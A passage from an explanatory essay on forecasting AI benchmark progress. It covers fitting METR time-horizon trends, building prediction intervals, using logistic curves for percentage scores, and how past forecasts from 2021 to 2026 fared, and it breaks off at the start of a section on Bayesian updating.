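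The right scale depends on the measure. Time horizons need a logarithmic scale, and percentages need a different one, covered below. A capability index may need no conversion. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one index. The frontier on this index rose in roughly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year, although the method did not use dates.

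### Fitting the line

METR's January 2026 results can serve as an example. Four of the re-estimated models from 2025 were at the frontier on release.

| Model | Months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Time horizon | log₂ of hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 60 minutes | 0.00 |
| o3 | 1.7 | 121 minutes | 1.01 |
| GPT-5 | 5.4 | 214 minutes | 1.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.0 | 320 minutes | 2.42 |

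The line has the form

log₂ H(t) = a + b·t,

where H is the horizon in hours, t is time in months, and the doubling time d is 1/b. The usual method, least squares, picks the a and b that make the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line as small as possible. Here a is 0.30 and b is 0.253, so the doubling time is 4.0 months.

Anthropic released its next model, Claude Opus 4.6, in early February 2026, 11.4 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The line gives 0.30 + 0.253 × 11.4 = 3.18 at that date, and 2^3.18 is about 9 hours.

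### What belongs in the interval

If ŷ is the line's prediction in log₂ hours for time t*, the prediction interval runs from ŷ − w to ŷ + w, where

w = k × √[ s² × (1 + 1/n + (t* − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²) + m² + (r/d)² ].

The forecaster then converts each end of the interval back into hours by raising 2 to the power of that value. The multiplier k depends on the interval's intended probability and the number of past results, n. For an 80% interval, k is 1.28 with plenty of past results but 1.89 with only four.

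The scatter, s, is the typical distance of past results from the line. In the example it is 0.34 doublings, or a factor of about 1.26. The formula includes it because the next model will not fall exactly on the line even if the forecaster knows the line perfectly.

The forecaster does not know the trend line perfectly. The 1/n covers uncertainty about the line's height, and the fraction after it covers uncertainty about the slope. That fraction compares the distance from t* to the average date of the past models, t̄, with the spread of their dates, so it grows as the forecast reaches further ahead. Even for Opus 4.6, less than three months after the last data point, uncertainty about the slope adds slightly more variance than the scatter does. The scatter and the uncertainty about height and slope together give an 80% interval of 4.6 to 18 hours.

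Measurement error can be counted twice, because past results already contain such errors and s therefore includes part of them. Errors that affect all models alike mostly cancel. The term m covers only additional error in the new measurement, and it matters when a model approaches the limit of the task suite. The upper end of METR's 95% interval was about 4 times the lower end for Opus 4.5, but about 12 times for Opus 4.6. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widens the published intervals by 14%.

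The last term covers uncertainty about the release date. If the forecaster could easily be wrong about the date by r months, the horizon could be off by r/d doublings. With an r of one month and an m of half a doubling, both reasonable guesses for early 2026, the interval widens to between 3.3 and 25 hours. A forecaster can avoid this term by publishing the whole trend line and reading the prediction off it once the company releases the model.

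A forecast for a fixed date, such as the end of the year, has to account for the time between records. The trend line runs through new records, but the frontier stays flat between them, so on most days the frontier is below the line. If records come every two and a half months and the doubling time is four months, the frontier is about 35% below the line just before the next record. METR may also take weeks to publish a result.

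Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR first estimated Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, then at 12 hours after correcting its calculation. The January figures for the older models predate that correction, so 14.5 hours is the fairer comparison. Both estimates fall inside even the narrower interval. This is only a mild success, because the decision to use 2025 alone was made with hindsight. Four points also give only a rough estimate of the slope, with an 80% range for the doubling time in this example of 2.9 to 6.2 months.

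### Which period to fit

Suppose a forecaster in late November 2025 wants to project Opus 4.5's horizon of about 5 hours forward thirteen months, to the end of 2026. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(13/d) over that period.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Growth in 13 months | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Models since 2019 | 3.6 times | 18 hours |
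| 4 months | Models since 2023 | 9.5 times | 48 hours |
| 3.6 months | METR's November 2026 update | 12 times | 61 hours |
| 2.9 months | Models since 2024, January 2026 suite | 22 times | About 110 hours |

Kwa and colleagues popularized the 7-month doubling time. METR's January 2026 fit to the whole series gives a slightly shorter one, 196 days. For models since 2023, METR found 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161. Metavert gives 129 days for METR's fit after the March correction. Newsroom America rounds the pace of METR's earlier chart to four months. A four-month doubling time gives a forecast of 48 hours, compared with 41 hours at 131 days. METR's interval gives a range of about 27 to 65 hours.

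The 3.6-month figure from Kinniment and colleagues was not yet available in November 2025. The table includes it because it is the natural candidate for forecasts made now, and because it is close to the four-month estimate despite being based on different tasks.

A long period is better to fit mainly because measurement errors matter less over it. It also gives the forecaster less freedom to pick a starting date that produces the answer they want. Changing a few models or tasks can shift a short fit a great deal. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on its old task suite and 89 days on the new one. For 2025 alone, *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time at about three months, while the four models above give four months.

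Fitting a trend to many years of data, however, means assuming that companies still make progress the way they did in 2019. In 2024 they began releasing reasoning models, which they train to work through a problem at length before answering. When Ho and colleagues extrapolated their index from September 2024, just before these models arrived, the forecast was slightly too low over the following year. They chose that date as the worst case. When they fitted a trend line with one change in slope and estimated its date from the data, the change fell in April 2024, with progress nearly twice as fast afterwards.

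The speed-up may not apply to every skill. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It found no speed-up on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, where models had no external tools, though there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Basing a forecast on a short period is therefore easier to justify for a coding benchmark than for one that tests judgment.

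Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes may also make progress look too fast in any fit that starts in 2023 or 2024. But the four models in the worked example all had horizons of an hour or more, and they still give a doubling time of about four months. This is some evidence that the faster pace is real, though four models is a very small sample.

For the next six months, the recent pace of around four months is the better starting point. It fits how models are built now, and two versions of the suite with quite different tasks produce roughly the same figure. For several years ahead, the seven-month pace deserves more weight, because the recent pace has lasted under three years and could easily change again.

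A forecaster can also combine the two doubling times. Someone in November 2025 who gave equal weight to seven and four months could average the number of doublings, 1.86 and 3.25, to get 2.55, for a central forecast of 29 hours. The range would then have to extend below 18 hours and above 48, because the forecaster doesn't know which pace is right and the ordinary scatter around the trend adds further uncertainty.

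### Scores that stop at 100%

A straight line eventually predicts an impossible result for a percentage score. The usual alternative is a logistic curve, a formula for the S-curve that such scores tend to follow. Ho and colleagues' model gives a reason to expect this shape. They assume that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α depends on how widely the difficulty of its tasks varies. Rearranged, this means that the log-odds of the score equal α(C − D). If capability grows by the same amount every month, the log-odds do too. The forecaster can fit a straight line to the log-odds and convert the answer back into a percentage.

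The Remote Labor Index, a useful test case, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

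The two results are just over twelve months apart. On a straight line, the score rises by a little over 3 points a month and reaches about 60% after another six months. On the logistic scale, the log-odds rose from −3.66 to −0.35, or about 0.27 a month. At that rate, they reach 1.26 after another six months, which is a score of 78%.

Both curves pass exactly through both points, so the data can't be used to choose between them. The data also can't be used to estimate scatter, because a line always fits two points exactly. In the formula for the interval, s has n − 2 in its denominator, which is zero here. Any range for this forecast must come from another source, such as the scatter on similar benchmarks.

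The forecast also depends heavily on Fable 5.2's score. In the table Anthropic published with that model, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both score about 21%. If the latest score had been 21% instead of 41.3%, the straight line would have given a forecast of about 30% and the logistic curve about 45%. Another result or two from the middle of the year would help show whether Fable 5.2 was unusually far ahead.

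The forecast also depends on the assumed ceiling. Scores may never reach 100% if some projects have faulty instructions or graders never agree that an agent's work is good enough. With a ceiling of 90%, the logistic forecast falls from 78% to about 73%. Ho and colleagues note that forecasting is especially hard before a benchmark reaches the steep part of its curve, since scores near zero hardly distinguish a test that is slightly too difficult from one that is far too difficult.

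For the Remote Labor Index, a logistic curve is still the more sensible default, since other benchmarks have tended to follow that shape. But the forecast from these two points is something like "probably between 50% and 85%", based on judgment rather than a formula.

### Will the line stay straight?

Time horizons have no fixed ceiling, and forecasters disagree about whether they will keep growing at a steady exponential rate, speed up or level off. The table shows five possible paths. It assumes a current frontier horizon of 40 hours, roughly the working week reported in November 2026, and a current doubling time of 3.6 months. It counts 2,000 hours as a working year.

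| Path | After 6 months | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling every 3.6 months | 127 hours | 41,000 hours, or 20 working years |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 133 hours | No finite value |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last | 123 hours | 6,200 hours, or 3 working years |
| Immediate return to 7-month doublings | 72 hours | 1,400 hours, or 8 working months |
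| Steady for one year, then no growth | 127 hours | 400 hours, or 10 working weeks |

On the second path, the doublings take 3.6 months, then 3.24, then 2.92 and so on. An infinite number of them fit into exactly 36 months. No real system can have an infinite horizon, so either the formula or the measure would stop making sense before then.

After six months, a speed-up and a slowdown of this size differ by only 10 hours, far less than the error in a single measurement, so a forecaster predicting only the next model can mostly ignore the dispute. For a three-year forecast, it matters more than anything else in the procedure, and a six-month track record can't settle it.

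The case for steady growth rests mainly on past growth. METR does not fit a logistic curve to its horizons because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. When the data cover only the early part of an S-curve, small changes in the data greatly change the estimated ceiling. In an early 2026 example from Astral Codex Ten, a team from Wharton fitted several curves to METR's data and predicted that progress would level off, but the next model landed well above their curve. The same essay argues that official forecasts of solar power have made this mistake year after year.

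The essay's rule for trends that nobody understands can be written as a formula. If a trend has lasted A years, the chance that it lasts at least x more is A / (A + x). For exponential growth in general, which the essay dates from 2019, this gives a 93% chance of lasting another six months and a 70% chance of another three years. For the faster pace since about April 2024, the chances are 84% and 47%. The formula assumes a particular probability distribution, and the essay questions what that distribution would imply for AI. Still, the formula shows why a pace can be a good basis for a six-month forecast but a poor one for a three-year forecast.

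People who expect growth to speed up point to AI's growing role in AI research. If better models help researchers build the next ones sooner, each doubling could take less time than the last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has about doubled in speed, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of that speed-up to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

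One increase in speed is not evidence that further increases will follow at shorter intervals. METR cautions that much of the evidence it saw inside Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. If the pace had doubled since October 2025, a four-month doubling time should have fallen to about two months. Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.6 months for public models, which shows no change of that size, though a recent change might not show up in an average over a longer period.

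The horizon could also shoot up without a matching jump in skill if agents can split long projects into shorter ones. In March 2026, Cotra pointed out that people can divide a month-long software project among a team much more easily than a one-hour bug fix. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, agents that can reliably do two-week tasks might be able to keep working almost indefinitely. She doubted this would fully work, because splitting up a big project well is itself a long task. To the extent it does work, though, horizons would grow faster than exponentially.

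The argument for a slowdown is that some sources of progress will run out. According to *METR Time Horizons*, much of the recent speed comes from companies spending more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers to practice problems. That spending can grow quickly only while it is a small part of a company's computing budget. The post therefore forecast a return to seven-month doublings during 2026 or 2027. Spending on chips also can't keep multiplying forever, since continuing the increase past 2030 would cost trillions of dollars.

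The slowdown has not yet appeared in METR's results, and the November figure is almost the same as the 3.5 months the post described early in the year. The argument for a slowdown may still prove right. Other evidence hints at slower progress, including Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal work. One reader of *METR Time Horizons* also noted that Opus 4.6, which looked far above trend at 50% reliability, was close to a straight line at 80%.

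A reasonable six-month forecast assumes steady growth and widens the range a little. Over three years, a single line with a narrow band is misleading whichever doubling time the forecaster picks. Ho and colleagues' extrapolation to October 2028 gives a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks, even when it assumes steady growth. Publishing several paths with a probability for each is better.

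### Checks against simpler forecasts

A fitted line is worth using only if it predicts better than methods that need no fitting. One such method predicts no change. Another predicts that the last jump will repeat, as a ratio for time horizons or in points for a capability index. The table compares forecasts for Opus 4.6 from these two methods and from the long-run pace with METR's first estimate, 14.5 hours.

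| Method | Forecast | Shortfall in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| No change from Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 1.4 |
| Seven-month doublings from Opus 4.5 | 6.8 hours | 1.1 |
| Repeat the jump from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 | 8.0 hours | 0.9 |
| Line through four models | 9.1 hours | 0.7 |

All four forecasts were too low, and the fitted line was closest. One release isn't enough to show that it is the best method, because the highest forecast will always be closest when the result is above all of them. Repeating the last jump also doesn't account for the time between releases, which was 3.6 months before Opus 4.5 and 2.4 months before Opus 4.6.

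A forecast of no change is hard to beat over short gaps. If the next record comes three weeks after the last one, a four-month doubling time implies an improvement of about 13%. METR's measurements are not precise enough to detect that reliably.

A proper comparison uses a backtest. For each of a series of past dates, the forecaster predicts the next model's result using only the results available at the time, then records the error. Costa recommends fixing the rules for this in advance and checking whether the intervals contained the right share of outcomes. If the 80% intervals contained only half of the outcomes, they were too narrow. The backtest should use the figures METR had published at the time, because later corrections include information the forecaster would not have had.

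### Joining different versions of a test

On METR's January 2026 suite, GPT-5 had a time horizon of 214 minutes and Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes, which implies a doubling time of about six months. METR had first measured GPT-5 at 138 minutes, on its original suite. Comparing that earlier figure with Opus 4.5's 320 minutes would imply a doubling time of about three months, but half of that apparent speed would come from the change of test.

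Costa measured this effect with seven models that METR had tested on both suites. Each doubling on the old suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), so progress looks faster on the new suite. A forecaster therefore can't join the two sets of results by multiplying every old result by the same factor. That would work if the suites differed only in overall difficulty, in which case the ratio would be 1.

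Costa calculates that a comparison of seven models can reliably detect a stretch only if it is about 25% or more, and that detecting one of 10% would take about 31 models. The result can also depend on the scale. When he compared MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, the corresponding number was close to 1 in log-odds, 1.3 in percentage points, and nearly 2 on a logarithmic scale.

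The safest approach is to use one version throughout and drop the models that researchers never retested on it. If that leaves too few models, the forecaster can convert the old results using models measured on both versions, and widen the forecast interval to account for conversion error. Combining versions has distorted the trend since 2019 only slightly, but it can ruin a forecast based on the last year alone. The new suite of November 2026 raises the problem again.

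Agreement between several charts may also be weaker evidence than it seems. In Costa's audit, 52 of the 71 quantitative results came from METR's time-horizon program. A mistake in its tasks or human completion times would affect all 52, as well as any other method calibrated on METR's figures.

### Writing the forecast down

A forecast is most useful if nobody can reinterpret it afterwards. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the field has few forecasts with known outcomes, which makes it hard to judge whose probabilities to trust. Costa's minimum requirements for a forecast include the exact target, the test version, the tools and computing budget available to the model, and a scoring plan.

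For the worked example, an adequate record would be quite short:

> This forecast, dated January 31, 2026, is for the next model to set a record for METR's 50% time horizon, on the January 2026 suite and with METR's standard setup. The median is 9 hours for a release in early February and rises by 19% for each month of delay. The 80% interval is 3.3 to 25 hours. The forecast is based on four frontier models from 2025. METR's first published estimate counts as the result. If METR changes the suite before measuring the model, the forecast is void.

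The last two sentences are easy to leave out. Without them, the forecaster could wait for the result before choosing between 14.5 and 12 hours, or claim success on a test that did not exist when they made the forecast.

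## How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

Most published forecasts of AI benchmark scores since 2021 have been too low. The main exceptions are a large survey of forecasts for 2025, which came close on most benchmarks, and a few forecasts of a bigger speed-up than occurred. The record is short, and many of the outcomes depended on the same few advances, so ten misses in one direction are weaker evidence of bias than they appear.

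### The MATH forecasts of 2021

In August 2021, the researchers who built MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best score each June from 2022 to 2025. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of the problems. The forecasters expected 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. In June 2022, Google's Minerva scored 50.3%, close to the forecast for 2025. By June 2023, the record was 69.6%. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict the best score by January 2025, which turned out to be 94.8%.

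The size of the first miss depended on Google publishing the Minerva result on the last day that counted. If it had published a day later, the record at the deadline would still have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic.

The forecasters had almost no trend on MATH to use, because researchers had tested very few models on it. But they could have looked at how fast scores had risen on other new benchmarks. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who knew of a few such cases would have had good reason to give a wider range.

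The forecasters also predicted results on three other benchmarks. They predicted 57.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the actual result was 67.5%. Their forecast was also slightly too low for a video test, and it was too high for a test of recognizing images altered to fool the model. The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals.

The conditions were poor because the website limited how wide a range people could enter and prizes averaged about $20 a question. But a team of experienced forecasters, paid about $2,500 and free to enter any range, also expected slow progress. The June 2022 result on MATH was already around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

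Some forecasters did much better the following year. In July 2022, the contest's organizer published his own ranges for June 2023, along with a list of the improvements he expected. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters to forecast threats to humanity and try to change each other's minds. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting mostly political and economic events. Four of the questions with known outcomes concern AI benchmarks or contests. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and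 wrong in the largest existential risk*.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts were less surprised than the superforecasters by all four AI results. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known outcomes, so the superforecasters' weakness seems specific to AI. Both groups expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology in general.

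Some of the superforecasters' error on MATH came from an outdated starting point. In the first round, around July 2022, their 95th percentile forecast for 2024 was 55%, although Minerva had just reached 50%. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament.

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. Individual participants did not beat either rule. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule but not that it beat the trend rule. This comparison covers all the topics, including many slow-moving quantities and unlikely events that did not happen, so it doesn't establish that extending a trend would have beaten the experts on AI.

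### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a project that explains AI developments to the public, asked 421 people to forecast AI progress over the following year. It recruited them mainly through its newsletter and X. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

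Epoch AI published the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Cybench consists of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which changed three of the starting scores. The revenue figures are the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for one month, multiplied by 12.

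| Measure | At the start | After o3 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that held the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | – | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | – | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

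The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. It was also more accurate than a forecast of no change on all five benchmarks, though only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified if the no-change forecast uses o3's score.

The outcomes in the table are less exact than they look. The final RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven tasks, and some strong models were never tested on it. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025. Epoch AI revised the OSWorld outcome up from 66.3% after publication, so the share of ranges in the last column may be based on the older figure.

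The largest benchmark miss was on Cybench. Epoch AI read the explanations that a few dozen participants had given and found two likely causes. Some participants had argued that the tasks looked hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny. This is the clearest case in the survey of people making worse forecasts because they set the trend aside, though a few dozen explanations are too few to establish how common each mistake was.

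The miss on SWE-bench Verified looks much smaller than the miss on Cybench in percentage points, but the two are comparable on the log-odds scale, which corrects for the S-curve. Forecasters expected about half the progress that occurred on Cybench and about twice the progress that occurred on SWE-bench Verified after o3. Some predicted a SWE-bench Verified score near the benchmark's practical ceiling because they relied on the rule that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Others had seen only the old starting score of 55%, which makes their overshoot less severe.

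The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. The organizers had given participants a figure from August 2024, but revenue had reached about $6.4 billion by December. If the median forecaster had applied the same growth to the newer figure, the forecast would have been about $22 billion. The outdated figure explains nearly half of the shortfall, measured as a ratio. The rest arose because many participants expected revenue to keep growing two- to threefold a year, and it grew almost fivefold.

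People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey. In her review on Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and had forecast revenue of only $17 billion. These results gave no reason to expect her to underestimate benchmark progress the following year.

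On January 14, 2026, she forecast the longest time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. In March, after METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours, assuming METR could measure horizons that long.

Cotra explained that she had reached the January figure by starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 5-hour horizon and applying the long-run trend, which she remembered as "two doublings a year". That gave 20 hours, and she added a little in case progress had sped up. When she checked the arithmetic in March, the long-run doubling time gave 16 hours, the pace since 2024 gave 43, and the pace during 2025 alone gave 54. She had also counted from the start of January, although Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 in late November, so all of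 these figures left out about a month of growth. She concluded that she should probably have used only the previous year's pace.

By METR's latest measurements, Cotra's January forecast was too low, and the March one currently looks too high. Faisal reports that leading models had a time horizon of a working week, or roughly 40 hours, in November. That is well above Cotra's January median and at her 80th percentile. At the 3.6-month doubling time in the same update, the time horizon would reach about 52 hours by the end of December.

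The March figure is close to a projection from Opus 4.6 at the 2025 pace. Twelve hours in early February, doubling every three and a half months, becomes about 100 hours by the end of the year. A projection from Opus 4.5 is closer to METR's November result. Opus 4.6 may therefore have been unusually strong for its date, or METR may have overestimated it.

This verdict is provisional because the working week is a rough, second-hand figure and Kinniment and colleagues used a new task suite. It can also depend on how METR treats cheating, since METR's upper estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June would have fulfilled Cotra's March forecast six months early.

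### Todd's scoring of 2025 and 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and he suggests that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

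Todd also scored his own answers as a member of a forecasting panel, which he had joined in August 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel, which includes 339 experts.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
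| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualized revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

His forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were higher than most people's. Models passed both within about four months, more than a year before the forecast date. His FrontierMath forecast was also lower than the AI Digest group's median of 40%, even though that group answered earlier and was forecasting for a date one year sooner. Evidently, people with experience in AI forecasting can still disagree on similar questions.

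Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster pace that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and new ones. He also measured progress on benchmarks in percentage points, whereas he now treats a rise from 2% to 4% as equal to one from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes in late 2025.

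AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making original discoveries.

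Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Greenblatt argued for an 8-hour time horizon by August 2025, which was too high by about two doublings. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later revised to 75%. But their scenario underestimated revenue. It gave the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

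Forecasters may also have overestimated AI progress before 2021. An analysis published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy cites a July 2021 review of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that users had expected faster progress than occurred. The tendency to underestimate progress may be specific to a period of unusually rapid progress and could disappear if progress slows.

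### Extrapolation compared with judgment

Only a few questions have both an expert's judgment and a plain extrapolation. The first row of the table uses the line fitted to four models from 2025 and a poll that one forecaster ran on X before METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6.

| Question | Judgment | Extrapolation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9 hours (poll) | 9.1 hours | 14.5 hours at first, later 12 |
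| Longest time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours in January, over 100 in March (Cotra) | 16, 43 or 54 hours | About 40 hours in November |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd), about 80% (Planned Obsolescence) | About 85% | 94% by September |

The 85% comes from Cotra's January forecasts. She extended Epoch AI's capability index at its recent growth rate of 15.5 points a year and converted the result to a FrontierMath score. She then lowered that score to about 80% because she expected progress to slow near the top of the scale, a reasonable adjustment that made the forecast less accurate.

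In each row, an extrapolation from recent data came closer than the judgments made at about the same time or earlier. But there are only three questions, and two of the extrapolations benefited from hindsight. Cotra also could not tell from METR's chart in January whether to expect 16 hours or 54, so she had to use judgment to choose which period to extrapolate from.

FrontierMath shows this difficulty even more clearly. A forecaster at the end of 2025 could have drawn a line on the log-odds scale through the latest score of 40.7% and one from a year earlier. Models had scored 2% just before o3, which scored 24% only weeks later. A line starting from o3's score would reach 60% by the end of 2026, while one starting from the earlier 2% would reach 96%.

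Crowds of forecasters can do better than the individual cases suggest. Metaculus analysed all the AI questions on its site and found that its combined forecasts clearly beat naive baselines. Its users did better at predicting quantities than at answering yes-or-no questions. However, a naive baseline is easier to beat than a well-chosen trend line.

### Ignoring the trend or missing the speed-up

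Cotra's January forecast was too low mostly because she used an old trend of two doublings a year. Time horizons had doubled about every 3.5 months in 2025, and METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months, so progress did not have to speed up again in 2026 to exceed her forecast. The faster pace was already in the data, but she wrote that it had been less prominent in her mind than the older rule. Todd made a milder version of the same mistake by averaging the two paces.

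Forecasters in early 2025 had a better reason to average the slower and faster rates. The faster pace was less than a year old, and a brief run of good results can look like a lasting change. Averaging was sensible given that uncertainty, but it became harder to defend with each new model that stayed on the faster trend.

The speed-up of 2024 also explains only part of the tournament's errors. In August 2023, well before the speed-up began, the Metaculus crowd gave a 50% chance that the best MMLU score in 2024 would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile. The Olympiad result is different because it came after companies had begun to train reasoning models, a change that nobody could have predicted from a chart in 2022.

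The errors in the revenue forecasts came from both an outdated starting figure and a real increase in growth. Cybench is the main case in which forecasters seem to have ignored the trend.

Forecasters could therefore have improved several of the worst forecasts by using information that was already public. The most useful habits were checking the latest score, fitting the recent pace of progress, and using a scale on which progress is roughly steady. None of these habits would have let forecasters predict Minerva or the sudden success in mathematics.

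### How wide the ranges were

The evidence on overconfidence is mixed. In the AI Digest survey, 81% of the 80% ranges for the five benchmarks contained the outcome, almost exactly the share expected if forecasters were well calibrated. Only 58% of the ranges for revenue did. The benchmark figure is based on only five outcomes, however many people forecast them, so it could have been very different in another year.

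Only about four in ten of the people who answered each benchmark question gave a usable range, and they may have been more careful than the rest. Some of the other answers were clearly careless, including RE-Bench forecasts above the highest score its designers thought possible.

Elsewhere, the ranges were usually too narrow. The 90% intervals from Hypermind's forecasters missed two of four results in 2022 and one of two in 2023. Todd missed on two of his five formal forecasts, both because progress was faster than he had allowed for. In the tournament, the superforecasters gave the four AI outcomes an average probability of just under 10%. All four outcomes depended on better language models, so a single mistake about the pace of progress could have caused all four misses.

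The choice of participants affects all of these results. The AI Digest group consisted of volunteers who followed AI closely and mostly expected it to transform the world soon. They might do well in a fast year and badly in a slow one, although the survey's respondents who expected faster progress and those who expected slower progress were similarly accurate, which counts against this. The researchers who forecast 2054 for the Millennium problems were answering a general survey about their field, and few of them had any record as forecasters. Cotra and Todd published their mistakes, which makes their cases unusually informative but not typical, since forecasters who were badly wrong and said nothing are missing from the record.

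## How much a new result should change a forecast

A new result should change a forecast only if some views of AI progress predicted it better than others. If every view predicted it about equally well, the forecast should hardly move, however good the new model is. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is a good test case for the rule because several forecasters had written down what they expected.

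### Priors and likelihood ratios

Suppose a forecaster is weighing two hypotheses. On the steady hypothesis, time horizons double every seven months, and on the fast one they double every three and a half. The prior is the probability the forecaster gives a hypothesis before seeing the result, here 70% for the steady pace and 30% for the fast one. The likelihood is how probable the result would be if a hypothesis were true. Dividing the steady pace's likelihood by the fast pace's gives the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule is then

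odds after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio.

A 70% probability of the steady pace means odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33. If the new result was twice as likely under the steady pace as under the alternative, the odds double to 4.67, a probability of 82%. If it was equally likely under both, the probability stays at 70%.

A second rule limits what the forecaster can expect to learn. Let S be the steady hypothesis and E some possible result. Then

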